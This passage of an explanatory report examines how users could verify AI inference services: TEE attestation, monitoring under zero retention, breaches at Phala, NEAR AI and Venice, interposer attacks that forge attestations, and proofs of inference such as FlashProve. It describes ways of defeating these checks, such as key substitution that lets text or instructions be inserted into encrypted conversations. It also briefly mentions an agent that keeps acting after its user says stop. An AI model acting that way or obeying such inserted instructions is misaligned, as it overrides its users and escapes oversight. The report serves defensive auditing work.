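That reasoning may not hold for the models behind most commercial agents, which are too large for one GPU. GPUs that share a model exchange data for every token, so encrypting those links could add more overhead. An OpenPcc token also ties one processor to one GPU, and the paper does not specify how to describe a model spread over many. NVIDIA has a method for attesting a group of its own GPUs together with the switches that connect them. The design paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic leaves the security of these connections out of scope. The OpenPcc results therefore show that attestation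 adds little overhead for a small model, and give some reason to hope that the overhead is acceptable for a large one.

### What outsiders can inspect

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs the cloud part of Apple Intelligence, is the best-known service of this kind. Apple publishes its serving images in a transparency log, so outside researchers can examine the software that is supposed to be running. According to *OpenPcc*, however, Apple has published only part of the source code and build process, so nobody outside can rebuild an image and compare the result. Apple also designs the chips and runs the authority that certifies them. Its attestation is therefore good evidence that a rogue technician in the data centre hasn't tampered with the service, but for a user who distrusts Apple itself, it is closer to Apple's own word than to proof.

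OpenPcc has Intel and NVIDIA vouch for machines that a different company operates, so a dishonest provider would need a chip maker's help, or a flaw in a chip, to forge the evidence. The user still has to trust both chip makers and Intel's online service.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic published a design in which the model's owner must be able to confirm which program gets access to the weights. They consider it beneficial for users to be able to confirm which program gets access to their data, but they make this "optional". Without it, they write, the user has to trust the model's owner explicitly. This is understandable because the design is partly meant to prevent theft of the weights. But a provider could follow the paper closely and still give users no way to check which program gets their data.

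OpenAI introduced Private Inference on September 29, 2026, and on November 25 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a pilot with a small group of customers. The product is in alpha, and OpenAI has given no date for general release. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that prompts and responses stay encrypted while OpenAI's models process them in "attested confidential environments", and that outsiders can verify the security of these environments. Neither this report nor *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, mentions published code, a public list of measurements or a named party that vouches for the hardware. Customers in the pilot may have access to all of these, but the only public support for the claim that outsiders can verify the system is OpenAI's own description.

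| System | Who vouches for the hardware | What outsiders can inspect | Whether the measurement covers the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPcc (prototype) | Intel and NVIDIA | Source code, but no reproducible system image yet | Not among the measured items, which are firmware, kernel and application code |
| Apple Private Cloud Compute (in use) | Apple | Serving images and part of the source code | *OpenPcc* does not specify |
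| Google Private AI Compute (in use) | Google, for its own AI chips | Neither source code nor binaries, according to *OpenPcc* | *OpenPcc* does not specify |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic (design) | The cloud provider's hardware | The design paper | Not among the measured items, which are the program, operating system and boot process |
| OpenAI Private Inference (pilot) | Not named in the two reports | Neither report describes published code or measurements | Not mentioned in the two reports |

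The last column matters most to someone worried about silent updates. If the measurement leaves out the weights, every check in the session would still pass after the provider swapped them.

Encrypting the weights doesn't let the user verify which weights the service is running. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a system in which the model's owner releases a decryption key only after the TEE has proved what it is running, so that the weights are readable only inside it. This protects the owner from the operator of the machines. But the owner holds the key and could use it to encrypt a different set of weights.

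A provider could extend the attestation to the model's weights with little computation. The measured program could contain the hash of the approved weights and refuse to load any others, or it could hash whatever it loads and add the result to the attestation. Llama-3 8B takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. At one gigabyte per second, hashing it would add about 16 seconds each time the node starts and no time to individual requests. The user would then know whether the weights had changed since last week.

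### From secret prompts to honest conduct

A user who wants proof of conduct can reuse many of these mechanisms. Hardware that stops an operator from reading a program's memory usually also prevents tampering, so an operator who can't read the user's request usually can't secretly change the answer either. The bound key identifies the node that replied, and the published measurement shows that the node runs the same software for everyone rather than a special build for one user.

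Some privacy protections in these systems make it harder to prove that an agent served its user. An OpenPcc node erases the decrypted prompt and the model's intermediate results before the response leaves it, so the node has no record to consult if the buyer later disputes the $139 order. The full OpenPcc design would also send traffic through a relay that hides who is asking, as Apple's system does, which makes it harder to tie an action to the person it was for.

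One remedy is to give the evidence to the user and keep nothing on the server. OpenGradient's TEE signs a hash of the request, a hash of the output and the time, so the user has a receipt even if the server keeps no records. But OpenGradient offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which do not release the weights of their leading models, so its TEE presumably forwards requests to those companies. If so, the signature shows what text passed through the TEE, but not which model wrote the output or what the model's developer added to the prompt.

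The session described earlier also assumed that the client ran on the buyer's phone. In most shopping apps the deployer's server calls the model, so that server would be the client. Private Inference, for example, is for business customers. It could give a shopping company good evidence that OpenAI can't read its requests, but the buyer would still have to trust the company about what those requests contained. The system prompt would be ordinary data inside the encrypted request, so measurements of OpenAI's software wouldn't cover it. To benefit, the buyer would also need an attested session with the deployer's harness and a way to learn which instructions it adds.

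Search results come from outside the TEE too. An attested agent can misjudge pair A because the shop sent it a misleading page, and the attestation will still be valid.

In their paper, Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that the owner of a model with dangerous capabilities may want to keep the weights inside protected hardware from the start of training, where even the owner can't access them directly. The aim is to prevent theft, but if the owner's staff could reach the weights only through audited programs, they would also find it much harder to secretly retrain the model to favour a sponsor.

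### Monitoring a sealed service for misuse

The main objection to sealing a model off from its provider is that the provider can then no longer see what people do with it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) argues that some serious misuse is visible only across several interactions. Someone might disguise an attack as routine research or spread it over several accounts. A system that examines each request separately and then deletes it would miss this. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic's answer was a 30-day retention period for the data of business customers who use Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

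OpenAI answers the objection by automating the monitoring. Its Private Safety Processing examines related interactions together. The content stays either in storage the customer controls or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys the customer controls. When the system finds a likely problem, OpenAI's staff receive the category and severity of the alert but not the text. The customer gets the full alert and can share the content, for example to appeal. Anthropic announced something similar in September. According to 凤凰网, its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards keep the data in the customer's own cloud account and send alerts directly to the customer, without routine review by Anthropic's employees.

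This is a good answer to the charge that privacy and monitoring are incompatible, but it is less clear whether outsiders can verify it. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that the architecture is feasible and the difficulty lies in verification. Gogia also observes that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it remembers something, so "zero retention" means that the customer retains the data. That arrangement is reasonable if the customer is honest, but a dishonest customer would control the evidence against it.

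Customer-held keys protect the content in storage, but the monitoring program has to decrypt it to analyse it. In its August post, OpenAI promises that staff can't see the content, but doesn't describe any attestation of the program that reads it. A TEE could provide evidence that the promise is kept. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads the OpenAI team that builds this infrastructure, argues that attestation and related tools can support strong safeguards without routine human access. Tetali also lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are difficult because a provider has to change its monitor quickly when attackers find a way around it, and someone has to review the new measurement that each change produces.

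The reviewers would need to examine the monitor's weights as well as its code. Suppose the provider quietly retrained the monitor to also raise a "fraud" alert whenever a customer discussed switching to a competitor. The alert would contain only a category and a severity, as promised, but the provider would learn something the customer wanted to keep private. An attestation that covered only the code would not reveal the change. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* therefore lists the abuse-monitoring system among the things users of these services still have to trust, along with the hardware's manufacturer and the network operators.

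The seal also has exceptions. OpenAI's data terms allow it to keep images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, under every privacy setting, because the law requires providers to report such material. After notifying a customer in writing, OpenAI may also withdraw zero retention from that customer for particular models if it considers this necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff could then read flagged content. The terms exclude OpenAI's agent-hosting service from zero retention entirely. Content from that service stays in monitoring logs for 30 days, and the agent's stored state remains until someone deletes it.

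These exits are defensible, but users can plan around them only if they know about them in advance. Attestation would help because the measured code would have to contain every route by which data can leave, including any the provider would rather not disclose.

Monitoring might eventually serve the user as well as the provider. One risk OpenAI lists is an agent that keeps acting after the user tells it to stop. An automated monitor could detect this and alert the customer. But in the shopping example the customer is the deployer, so the buyer would find out only if the deployer passed the alert on.

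## How attested services have failed

A provider can build every part of an attested session and still leave its users exposed. In November 2026, outsiders found serious weaknesses at Phala, NEAR AI and Venice, three companies that sell inference inside TEEs. Venice resells access to models that other companies run. In each case, it matters why the attestation didn't protect users. It may have been false, meaning the hardware attested to software that wasn't running. It may have been true but revealed a problem that nobody acted on. Or it may have been true but didn't cover the part that failed.

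### Secrets planted in prompts

The study that exposed the problem at Phala used canaries, fake secrets that serve as bait, rather than attestation. According to Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, researchers at the industrial security company Dragos planted them in two million prompts to AI services. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that the secrets included login keys for an empty Amazon cloud account. Nobody had a legitimate reason to use such a key, so if someone tried to log in with one, the researchers could tell which prompt had been read.

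The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that intruders stole data from three inference providers for months without the providers knowing. In the largest breach, Dragos had sent one provider a couple of hundred keys, one per request, during a few short periods in late October, and the intruder took every request. The provider had rejected some of these requests before they reached a model, so the intruder was probably copying traffic as it entered the provider's systems. Some stolen requests also carried a "Zero Data Retention" flag, which is supposed to mean that nobody stores the prompt, but Moore wrote that such a flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

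Other leaks happened without a break-in. A Chinese AI lab, which Dragos did not name, opened the planted links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those that customers had marked not to be collected or retained. American companies that host the same models passed prompts back to the lab. The Hacker News also describes a seller that adds about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. That is enough for several hundred words of instructions, far more than a seller would need to tell an agent to favour one brand of headphones.

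A canary that someone uses is strong evidence of a leak, but an unused one is much weaker evidence of safety. Suppose an intruder copies a share *p* of all requests and tries a share *q* of the keys found in them. If each canary is independent, the chance that none of *n* canaries reveals the intruder is:

*(1 − pq)ⁿ*

If *pq* is 1%, 300 canaries miss the intruder about 5% of the time. But if the intruder copies everything and never tries a key, *q* is zero and even two million canaries won't detect the intrusion. The method also detects only reading, so it would miss a provider that rewrote answers to favour a sponsor and left the keys alone.

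OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests to many inference providers, responded to the study by removing three of them. It also withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution (an endpoint is one provider's access point for one model). Before the study, OpenRouter had relied on the providers' own claims when applying the label. In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), the company promises to run similar tests continuously and to trace where providers forward requests.

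### A server in developer mode

Phala sells only TEE-based inference. In its review of 2025, it advertised an audit trail "that even the cloud operator can't tamper with". OpenRouter had not named the providers it removed by 1 December 2026, but *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that Phala was apparently one of them. OpenRouter's announcement links to Phala's incident report. OpenRouter had been sending Phala between 40 and 75 billion tokens a day, and has sent none since 11 November.

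The intruder got in through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which the TEE did not protect. The breached server was running in a developer bypass mode, which engineers use to test software without its usual protections. Miller argues that the TEE should have stopped the exploit if Phala had used it properly.

Nothing in Miller's account suggests that a chip signed a false statement, so this looks like a case of ignored evidence. Outsiders had also seen warning signs. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had reported that Phala's production traffic was passing through software left in a bypass mode. Miller had found a related weakness in May. Every Phala model started from a developer image, with a startup script that let the operator log in remotely, Miller reported in *Is private inference real yet?* (written as amiller). The hardware measured that script, so the attestation accurately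 covered the login. The login and the bypass mode may be separate weaknesses, but a strict client would have rejected both.

A client that only compares the measurement with the value Phala publishes would have accepted the developer image, because Phala was running what it published. amiller concluded that no check on the user's side could close this gap, so a user could avoid the risk only by refusing the service.

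Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) describes a different problem, from June. The interface through which customers manage their protected machines had a flaw, and an attacker used it to add a malicious startup script to some of the machines. The script may have read decrypted secrets. If the hardware measured startup scripts too, the measurement would have changed, and a customer watching it could have noticed. The management interface is therefore part of the trusted computing base unless something checks what it does.

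Miller observes that TEE-based providers carry 0.5% or less of OpenRouter's roughly 25 trillion daily tokens, yet account for one of the three removals. This is weak evidence that these providers are less secure than others. Intruders break into companies, so it would be better to compare removals with the share of providers that are TEE-based than with their share of tokens. Even then, three removals are a very small sample.

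### A flaw inside the protected software

NEAR AI's confidential requests were exposed even though its attestation appears to have been accurate. The company ran SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, inside its TEEs. SGLang has control functions that should be protected by an administrator password, but NEAR AI had never set one. Its proxy, which screens incoming requests, was supposed to keep outsiders away from these functions, but a bug let an attacker through. The attacker ran code on an inference server between 6 and 8 November.

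According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the attacker could have observed the requests that this server was processing on 8 November, including those in confidential mode. The company concedes that confidential computing does not protect against flaws in the software inside the protected environment. The server was running the published code and configuration, but that version had a security flaw.

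Taking over a program after it has started does not change its measurement, so a phone that requested a fresh attestation during the attack would have received a valid one. NEAR AI reports only that the attacker could have read requests. But an attacker who can run code inside the program that serves a model can presumably also alter the model's answers, so the buyer's recommendation for pair B could come from the attacker.

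One of the exposed functions replaces the model's weights while the server is running. Even without an attack, a measured program with such a function can end up running different weights from those it first loaded. To rule out silent updates, an auditor would have to check that the function is disabled or that the attestation records every use of it.

The attacker then reached systems without hardware protection, including 18 agents on an older deployment, and retrieved their chat histories, settings and logs. Even a customer who had fully verified NEAR AI's model servers could have had an agent whose memory was stored on an ordinary machine.

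### A key outside the encryption

A researcher who writes under the name KTibow found a weakness in Venice, which passes encrypted requests to TEEs that other companies run. The user encrypts each request so that only the TEE can read it, and includes a public key with which the TEE should encrypt its answer. That public key travels outside the encryption. Miller reports that Venice's server rewrites the part of the message containing the key on every request, so an insider, or anyone who broke into the server, could substitute a different key and read the answers. The report does not describe an actual theft.

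The attestation was again true, and it proved that the request would reach the right machine. But the attested program encrypted its answer with whichever key it received, so the answer could have gone to the wrong person. The prototype session described earlier avoids this weakness because the TEE encrypts the answer with a key it has already agreed with the phone.

For an agent's user, the ability to change a message is more worrying than the ability to read it. Someone who substituted the key could decrypt an answer, replace pair A with pair B and re-encrypt it for the buyer, unless the TEE also signs its answers. In a post that Miller reproduces, KTibow writes that Venice or Phala could insert text into a supposedly end-to-end encrypted conversation. KTibow worried that this text could make the model repeat the conversation, but it could also be an instruction to favour a partner.

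### Why volunteer auditors missed the flaws

Volunteers had examined the code behind two of these failures before anyone reported them. Teemoon, a company that makes an Android app for NEAR AI, had reviewed every software image that NEAR AI had released since July, dozens in all. In August it noted that the control functions required no password, and in September that only the proxy blocked outside access to them. Teemoon later wrote that its audits had missed both steps of the attack, which were a bug in the proxy and a control function that could run an attacker's code.

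Volunteers missed Venice's weakness in four reviews from March onwards, including one by Miller. The reviews were hardly independent, since all four covered the same code and Juraj Bednar wrote two of them, so a fifth of the same kind would probably have added little. By comparison, four independent reviews, each with a 50% chance of missing the weakness, would all miss it only one time in sixteen.

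Miller describes the basic method of these audits as looking for places where the host could change what runs, or what it can reach, without the attestation showing it. This is a sensible way to catch a dishonest operator, but it is less suited to finding an ordinary bug in an honest operator's software, such as the one in NEAR AI's proxy, or a misplaced key that a reseller handles before the message reaches the attested machine.

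Professional auditors hired by companies have found many problems. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) lists 28 issues, including eight severe ones that might have let attackers bypass the service's privacy guarantees. The paper's first lesson is never to trust data that the measurement leaves out. In 2025, the firm zkSecurity audited dstack, a component shared by Phala, NEAR AI and Venice. Miller knows of no other professional audit of the software behind those services.

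Bounties give outsiders a reason to keep looking after an audit ends. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw in Apple's Private Cloud Compute that earned its finder $150,000 from Apple. None of the private inference providers Miller knows of has a bounty programme that covers this software, so a volunteer may earn nothing for finding a serious flaw that an attacker can use to steal customers' prompts.

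Systematic auditing would therefore have to cover the whole route from the user's device to the model, including dashboards, proxies and management interfaces. Auditors would have to attack the running system as well as read its code, because NEAR AI's breach depended on two faults in different programs. They would also need to estimate how many flaws they miss. A provider could plant flaws for them to find, as Xie and colleagues did with their small gateway, though planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones.

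The audit also has to be able to halt use of the service. When teemoon reported the missing password in August, the service carried on as before. amiller describes a stricter client, hermes, which refuses to connect after NEAR AI changes its software until a reviewer has approved the new version. This rules out unannounced changes, but a reviewer could still approve a bad version. It would presumably also lock users out for a while after an urgent security fix, and with dozens of releases in a few months, somebody would have to pay reviewers to work quickly.

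### False attestations

None of the November cases required a false attestation, but researchers have found several ways to produce one. Some rely on mistakes in the software that checks attestations. On Intel's chips, a small program called the quoting enclave signs each attestation. Phala (2026) disclosed in February that its checking library had not required proof that the signer was a genuine quoting enclave, so it could have accepted an attestation from an unauthorised enclave. Phala rated the flaw critical and fixed it with a software update.

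Attacks on the hardware are much harder to fix. Starting in autumn 2025, researchers showed they could defeat a TEE's memory encryption by placing a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the processor and a memory module.

| Attack | Memory | Protections affected | What the attacker could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Extract attestation keys and forge attestations |
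| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Interfere with encrypted memory |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, NVIDIA's confidential mode | Read memory traffic and infer secret keys |
| DDRop (September 2026) | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Read and change protected memory, and falsify a measurement |

SGX is an older Intel design that protects a single program, and SEV-SNP is AMD's counterpart to TDX. Current servers use DDR5 memory, the successor to DDR4. All four attacks need physical access to the machine. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) reports that TEE.fail takes about three minutes and also requires control of the server's operating system. DDRop likewise requires control of the server's software and brief access to the hardware. Its interposer costs under $200, according to *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel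 TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026).

DDRop exploits a trade-off in the design of these chips. The makers left out a guarantee called freshness so that the chips could protect a cloud server's large memory at an acceptable speed. Without it, the processor can decrypt what it reads but cannot check whether the data is the latest version. If the interposer blocks an update, the processor keeps using the old data without detecting an error. The attack used this to overwrite the launch measurement of a virtual machine on an up-to-date TDX system, so that a machine under an attacker's control could pass as a trusted one. It also read a victim's memory and switched on the victim's debug mode, but those two results were shown only in TDX's default mode.

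The buyer's phone cannot detect a false measurement, because the signature is genuine and the measurement matches the published one even though the machine is running something else. An extracted key may be worse, because an attacker can use the key from one broken machine to sign attestations for any number of others, including machines with no protection at all. A client that accepts every genuine Intel signature depends on the physical security of every chip whose key Intel has not revoked.

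### Who has access to the machine

Intel and AMD replied that these products do not promise to prevent physical attacks of this kind. That fairly describes the design, which assumes that the machine stands in a well-guarded data centre. Schneier objects that secure enclaves are supposed to protect against exactly this threat. The user here needs protection from the company that runs the service, and a promise that does not cover attacks by people with access to the building may not cover attacks by that company's own staff.

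Phala's responses to two attacks show how little changing chips can help. After WireTap, Phala acknowledged that trust collapses once someone extracts SGX's attestation keys, and said it would move to TDX and NVIDIA's protections. TEE.fail affected both about a month after WireTap appeared. Phala (2025) then told its cloud customers that they remained fully protected, but conceded that attestation alone doesn't prove where a workload runs.

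Much of the work since then has tried to supply that missing proof. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a scheme called Proof of Cloud, in which witnesses confirm that a particular TEE belongs to a known cloud operator, even if the operator doesn't support the scheme. A client could then reject a genuine chip in an unknown building. Academic researchers have developed a more formal version called data centre execution assurance. Cloud companies have moved more slowly. The same article reports that Google Cloud's attestation contains no real endorsement by the operator for TDX or SEV-SNP machines, and that outsiders still cannot reproduce Google's firmware because Google builds it with private tools.

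Knowing that a server is in a large cloud operator's building helps because a dishonest provider would need someone else's help to tamper with it. If a shopping company rents its machines from such an operator and cannot enter the building, it would have to bribe or deceive someone there to install an interposer. The operator has a strong reason to refuse, because its business depends on many other customers. If the shopping company keeps the server in its own office, it can install the interposer itself, but the buyer's phone would receive the same attestation from either place. Knowing the location does not repair the hardware, and another attack, DDRop, appeared almost a year after TEE.fail.

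Google and Apple, which vouch for their own chips, may be in a similar position to the company with the server in its office. Proof that one of their machines is in their own data centre would show only that the company under suspicion has physical access to it.

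## Proving or re-running the model's computation

An attestation loses its value when someone with physical access to the machine tampers with the chip that signs it. A cryptographic proof of inference (running a trained model) avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on a trusted chip. A user could check the proof on an ordinary computer even if the provider owned the building, the servers and the chip factory. However, producing the proof takes dozens of times as much computing as producing the answer.

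The best-known system of this kind is FlashProve, an open-source prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) sets out the aim of letting a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Alternatively, a verifier can check randomly chosen parts of the work, or someone who holds the weights can run the model again and compare the results. Both alternatives require less computation but give weaker assurance.

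### What the proof establishes

Suppose the model has read the search results and its next output is an order for pair B. A proof of inference then establishes a statement that Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, gives in roughly this form: the provider knows weights *W* that match its published commitment, and

*y = f_W(x; r)*

Here *x* is the whole text the model received, *r* is the random seed used for sampling, and *y* is the output. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it also keeps the weights secret. A provider would have to break the cryptography to produce a valid proof for an output that its committed weights would not give. So the proof counts as evidence even when the provider is under suspicion.

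The equation covers a single call to the model. A purchase that takes ten calls needs ten proofs, and none of them covers what the harness does between calls.

### How a provider builds the proof

The provider starts by committing to the weights. The verifier will later need to check small pieces of the file without seeing the rest, which a plain hash of the file doesn't allow, so FlashProve and Sable encode the weights with a Reed–Solomon code, a type of error-correcting code, and build a Merkle tree over the result. The code treats a list of *n* numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates it at more than *n* points (2*n* in Sable). Two different polynomials of this kind agree at fewer than *n* points, so changing a single weight changes more than half of Sable's encoded list. A verifier can then detect a change by checking a small random selection of positions, although the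 full protocols also have to check that the list is a valid encoding.

Next, the provider needs a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. A proof system needs an exactly defined function, but models normally run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every step in a way that varies with the hardware and software. The proof system also works modulo a large prime, so numbers that exceed the prime wrap round to small ones. In arithmetic modulo 7, for example, 3 × 4 equals 5, and a dishonest provider could claim 5 as the product. Solberg's system uses a prime of about 2³¹, and a single sum inside the model can reach 2²⁹. The system therefore limits the size of the numbers at every step to guarantee that none of them wrap.

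Most of the model's work consists of multiplying matrices. Suppose the provider claims that *A* times *B* equals *C*, where each matrix has *n* rows and *n* columns. Recomputing the product in the ordinary way takes about *n³* multiplications. Instead, a verifier can pick a random list of numbers *v* after the provider has fixed *C*, and test whether

*A(Bv) = Cv*

This takes about 3*n²* multiplications, which for *n* = 4,096 is over a thousand times fewer than recomputing the product. If even one entry of *C* is wrong, the chance that a check with a random *v* misses it is at most one divided by the prime.

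This simple test requires the verifier to hold the weights. To avoid that, Sable uses a method called the sumcheck protocol, as does DeepProve, a system that Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, tested on two smaller models. Each entry of the product is a sum:

*C[i, j] = Σₖ A[i, k] · B[k, j]*

The verifier asks about a random combination of all the entries, and the provider proves the resulting sum in rounds that each halve the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. At the end, the verifier needs only one number derived from *A* and one from *B*. One matrix contains weights, and the provider proves its number by opening the commitment. The other contains the output of the previous layer, so its number becomes the next claim to check. In Sable, the verifier repeats this process backwards through the model to the input text, which it already has.

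Some steps, such as the softmax that turns the model's scores into probabilities, aren't sums of products. For these steps the systems use lookup tables of permitted input-output pairs, and the provider proves that every pair it used appears in the table. Solberg counts about 700 billion lookups for one sequence of 16,384 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters.

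The protocol relies on random challenges that the provider can't predict. The verifier could send them in a live exchange, but then nobody else could check the result later. Instead, the provider computes each challenge by hashing everything it has committed to so far. It can't choose the challenge directly, but it can change what it commits to and hash again to get a different one. This matters for the methods below that need less computation.

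### FlashProve on a 400-billion-parameter model

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, which means only some of its parameters run for each token. According to 孙 (2026), in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, each mixture-of-experts layer contains 128 specialised blocks, called experts. For each token, the model picks one of these and also runs a shared expert. About 17 billion parameters are active for any token. FlashProve can handle such a large model because it proves only the computation that took place, along with the fact that the model picked the right expert, without revealing which one.

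Preparing the commitment took about 39 minutes. After that, a single H100 GPU with 24 processor cores proved one request of 1,024 tokens in about 58 seconds. It proved 24 requests together in about 223 seconds, or 110 tokens per second. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that batches of 64 were slightly faster, at 123 tokens per second, but unreliable on a GPU with 80 GB of memory. Each proof is 18.78 MB. The user's computer needs about 17 seconds to check it with 24 threads and 21 seconds with one, so an ordinary laptop should be able to check it.

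VerInf, the system that produced the previous proof of the same model, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens and another 17.7 hours to verify the 93.6 GB proof. It ran on a DGX Spark, a small desktop machine, so the comparison overstates FlashProve's advantage. Even so, *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a verification workshop, says Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois described two years of progress in closing the gap between proving and running a model. The report calls real-time proofs for leading models increasingly plausible in the coming years.

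For now, proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model, or 94 times at the highest load tested. The baseline was an eight-GPU server that processed the same requests without generating replies. Generating replies takes more GPU time, because a model can process a whole prompt at once but has to produce a reply one token at a time. The ratio would presumably be lower for a normal conversation.

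Anthropic called the work "intermediate progress", according to *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). Several restrictions keep it from being a service that a buyer of headphones could use.

FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens of context, which a shopping agent's instructions and search results would easily exceed. By default, each proof also checks only one output token, the one that follows the context. It confirms that the committed model gives that token the highest score, which is how greedy decoding chooses each token. The buyer would care about that token if the context ended just before the model wrote "A" or "B", but in most other places it would be a common word such as "the".

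FlashProve has an optional setting that checks every token of a reply, and 孙 reports that this took no measurably longer. However, Solberg points out that the setting applies a looser criterion than greedy choice, which always picks the most likely token. Neither this setting nor the default checks random sampling, which commercial services commonly use.

The looser criterion makes sense because FlashProve's integer model and the ordinary 16-bit model don't always give the same token the top score. On two sets of Wikipedia text, their top-scoring tokens differed at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. Suppose a provider served a 200-token reply with the ordinary model and then tried to prove it with the integer one. If each token had an independent 6.8% chance of differing, the whole reply would match less than once in a million attempts. The real odds would be better, because models' predictions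 tend to be more certain on their own text than on Wikipedia's. But an honest provider would still often fail a check that required every token to match.

Providers can avoid the mismatch by serving the integer model itself, as Sable requires. Its integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same top token as the original at 86.3% of positions. On standard tests of knowledge and school mathematics, the integer versions of two newer Qwen models came within two percentage points of the originals. That seems a small loss for most purposes, though a provider competing on benchmark scores may not accept it.

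The provider also has to replace the commitment regularly. To keep the weights secret, FlashProve can use one commitment for at most 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests in batches of 24. A provider with a million requests a day would need a new one roughly every 16 days. Because each commitment hides the weights, two commitments to the same weights look unrelated. Unless the provider proved that the weights had stayed the same, users couldn't tell a routine replacement from an update to the model.

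The checking software must also be sound, as the flaw in Phala's attestation library showed. Anthropic's team proved the protocol's main security properties in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and wrote one verifier in Lean and a faster one in C++. The two agreed on every test proof. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system. An auditor still has to compare them by hand, but only once for each version of the verifier, and this is a much smaller job than auditing a whole inference service.

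Finally, the provider replies at once and proves the reply later on separate machines, so a user might act on a false answer before learning it was false. For a purchase, the harness could hold the order until the proof arrives. Someone buying headphones would probably accept a wait of a few minutes, but someone trying to book the last seat on a flight might not.

### A billion tokens a day

To prove all of its tokens, a provider handling a billion a day would need about 105 GPUs, if each one proved 110 tokens per second without a break, or about 9.5 million a day. That rate counts every token in the context window, including the prompt, and the number of GPUs needed changes a great deal with the definition of a proved token.

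| System and what it counts | Rate | Needed for a billion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| FlashProve, every token in the window | 110 per second | 105 H100s |
| FlashProve, reply tokens, with the whole reply checked | 39.1 per second | 296 H100s |
| FlashProve, reply tokens, with one checked per proof | 0.11 per second | about 107,500 H100s |
| Sable on Qwen2.5-32B, every token in the sequence | 44.3 per second | 261 GPUs |
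| DeepProve on Gemma 3, generated tokens | 86 per minute | 8,075 provers |
| DeepProve, distributed over several machines | 1,855 per minute | 374 groups of machines |

The third row is mainly a warning about the headline figure, since nobody would prove a billion reply tokens one at a time. The second row is the fairest comparison with DeepProve. FlashProve checks reply tokens about 27 times as fast as DeepProve does on Gemma 3, a much smaller open model from Google, but FlashProve's criterion is looser. DeepProve is older and had the different goal of proving every generated token of a reply, at a time when most systems covered one token or one part of the model. Its proofs take only 1 to 3.7 seconds to verify.

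A large company can afford a few hundred GPUs, but a billion tokens a day is a small workload. Phala alone was receiving 40 to 75 billion tokens a day from OpenRouter before the November breach, and proving those at FlashProve's best reliable rate would have taken 4,200 to 7,900 H100s. Proving OpenRouter's daily total of about 25 trillion tokens would take 2.6 million H100s.

The cost looks less prohibitive per purchase. Solberg puts the price of proving a 4,096-token request with Sable at 6.4 cents. Ten such requests would add 64 cents to a $139 order. Some buyers might pay that if the agent were choosing a mortgage, and a few might for headphones. Sable isn't suitable for secret models as it stands, because its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. The proof for each 4,096-token request is also 134.8 MiB, so the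 buyer would download well over a gigabyte for ten requests.

### Checking a random sample

A provider doesn't have to prove everything to make cheating risky. Suppose it publishes a commitment each evening to all the day's requests and replies. An auditor then picks *n* of them at random and demands a proof for each. If the provider used the wrong model for a share *f* of the requests, the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is:

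*1 − (1 − f)ⁿ*

With *f* at 1% and *n* at 300, this comes to 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95.1%, by the same arithmetic as for the 300 canaries. FlashProve could prove 300 requests in about 48 minutes on one H100. The sample doesn't have to grow with the provider's traffic.

Sampling works much less well against rare cheating. If the provider alters one request in a thousand, an auditor who checks 300 samples will catch it only 26% of the time, and needs about 3,000 samples to catch it 95% of the time. A provider might also cheat on only one kind of request. If headphone orders make up one request in 10,000 and the provider tampers with all of them, an auditor who checks 300 samples from the whole day's traffic will catch it about 3% of the time. An auditor who sampled only shopping requests would be far more likely to catch it, which is a reason to let groups of users choose their own samples.

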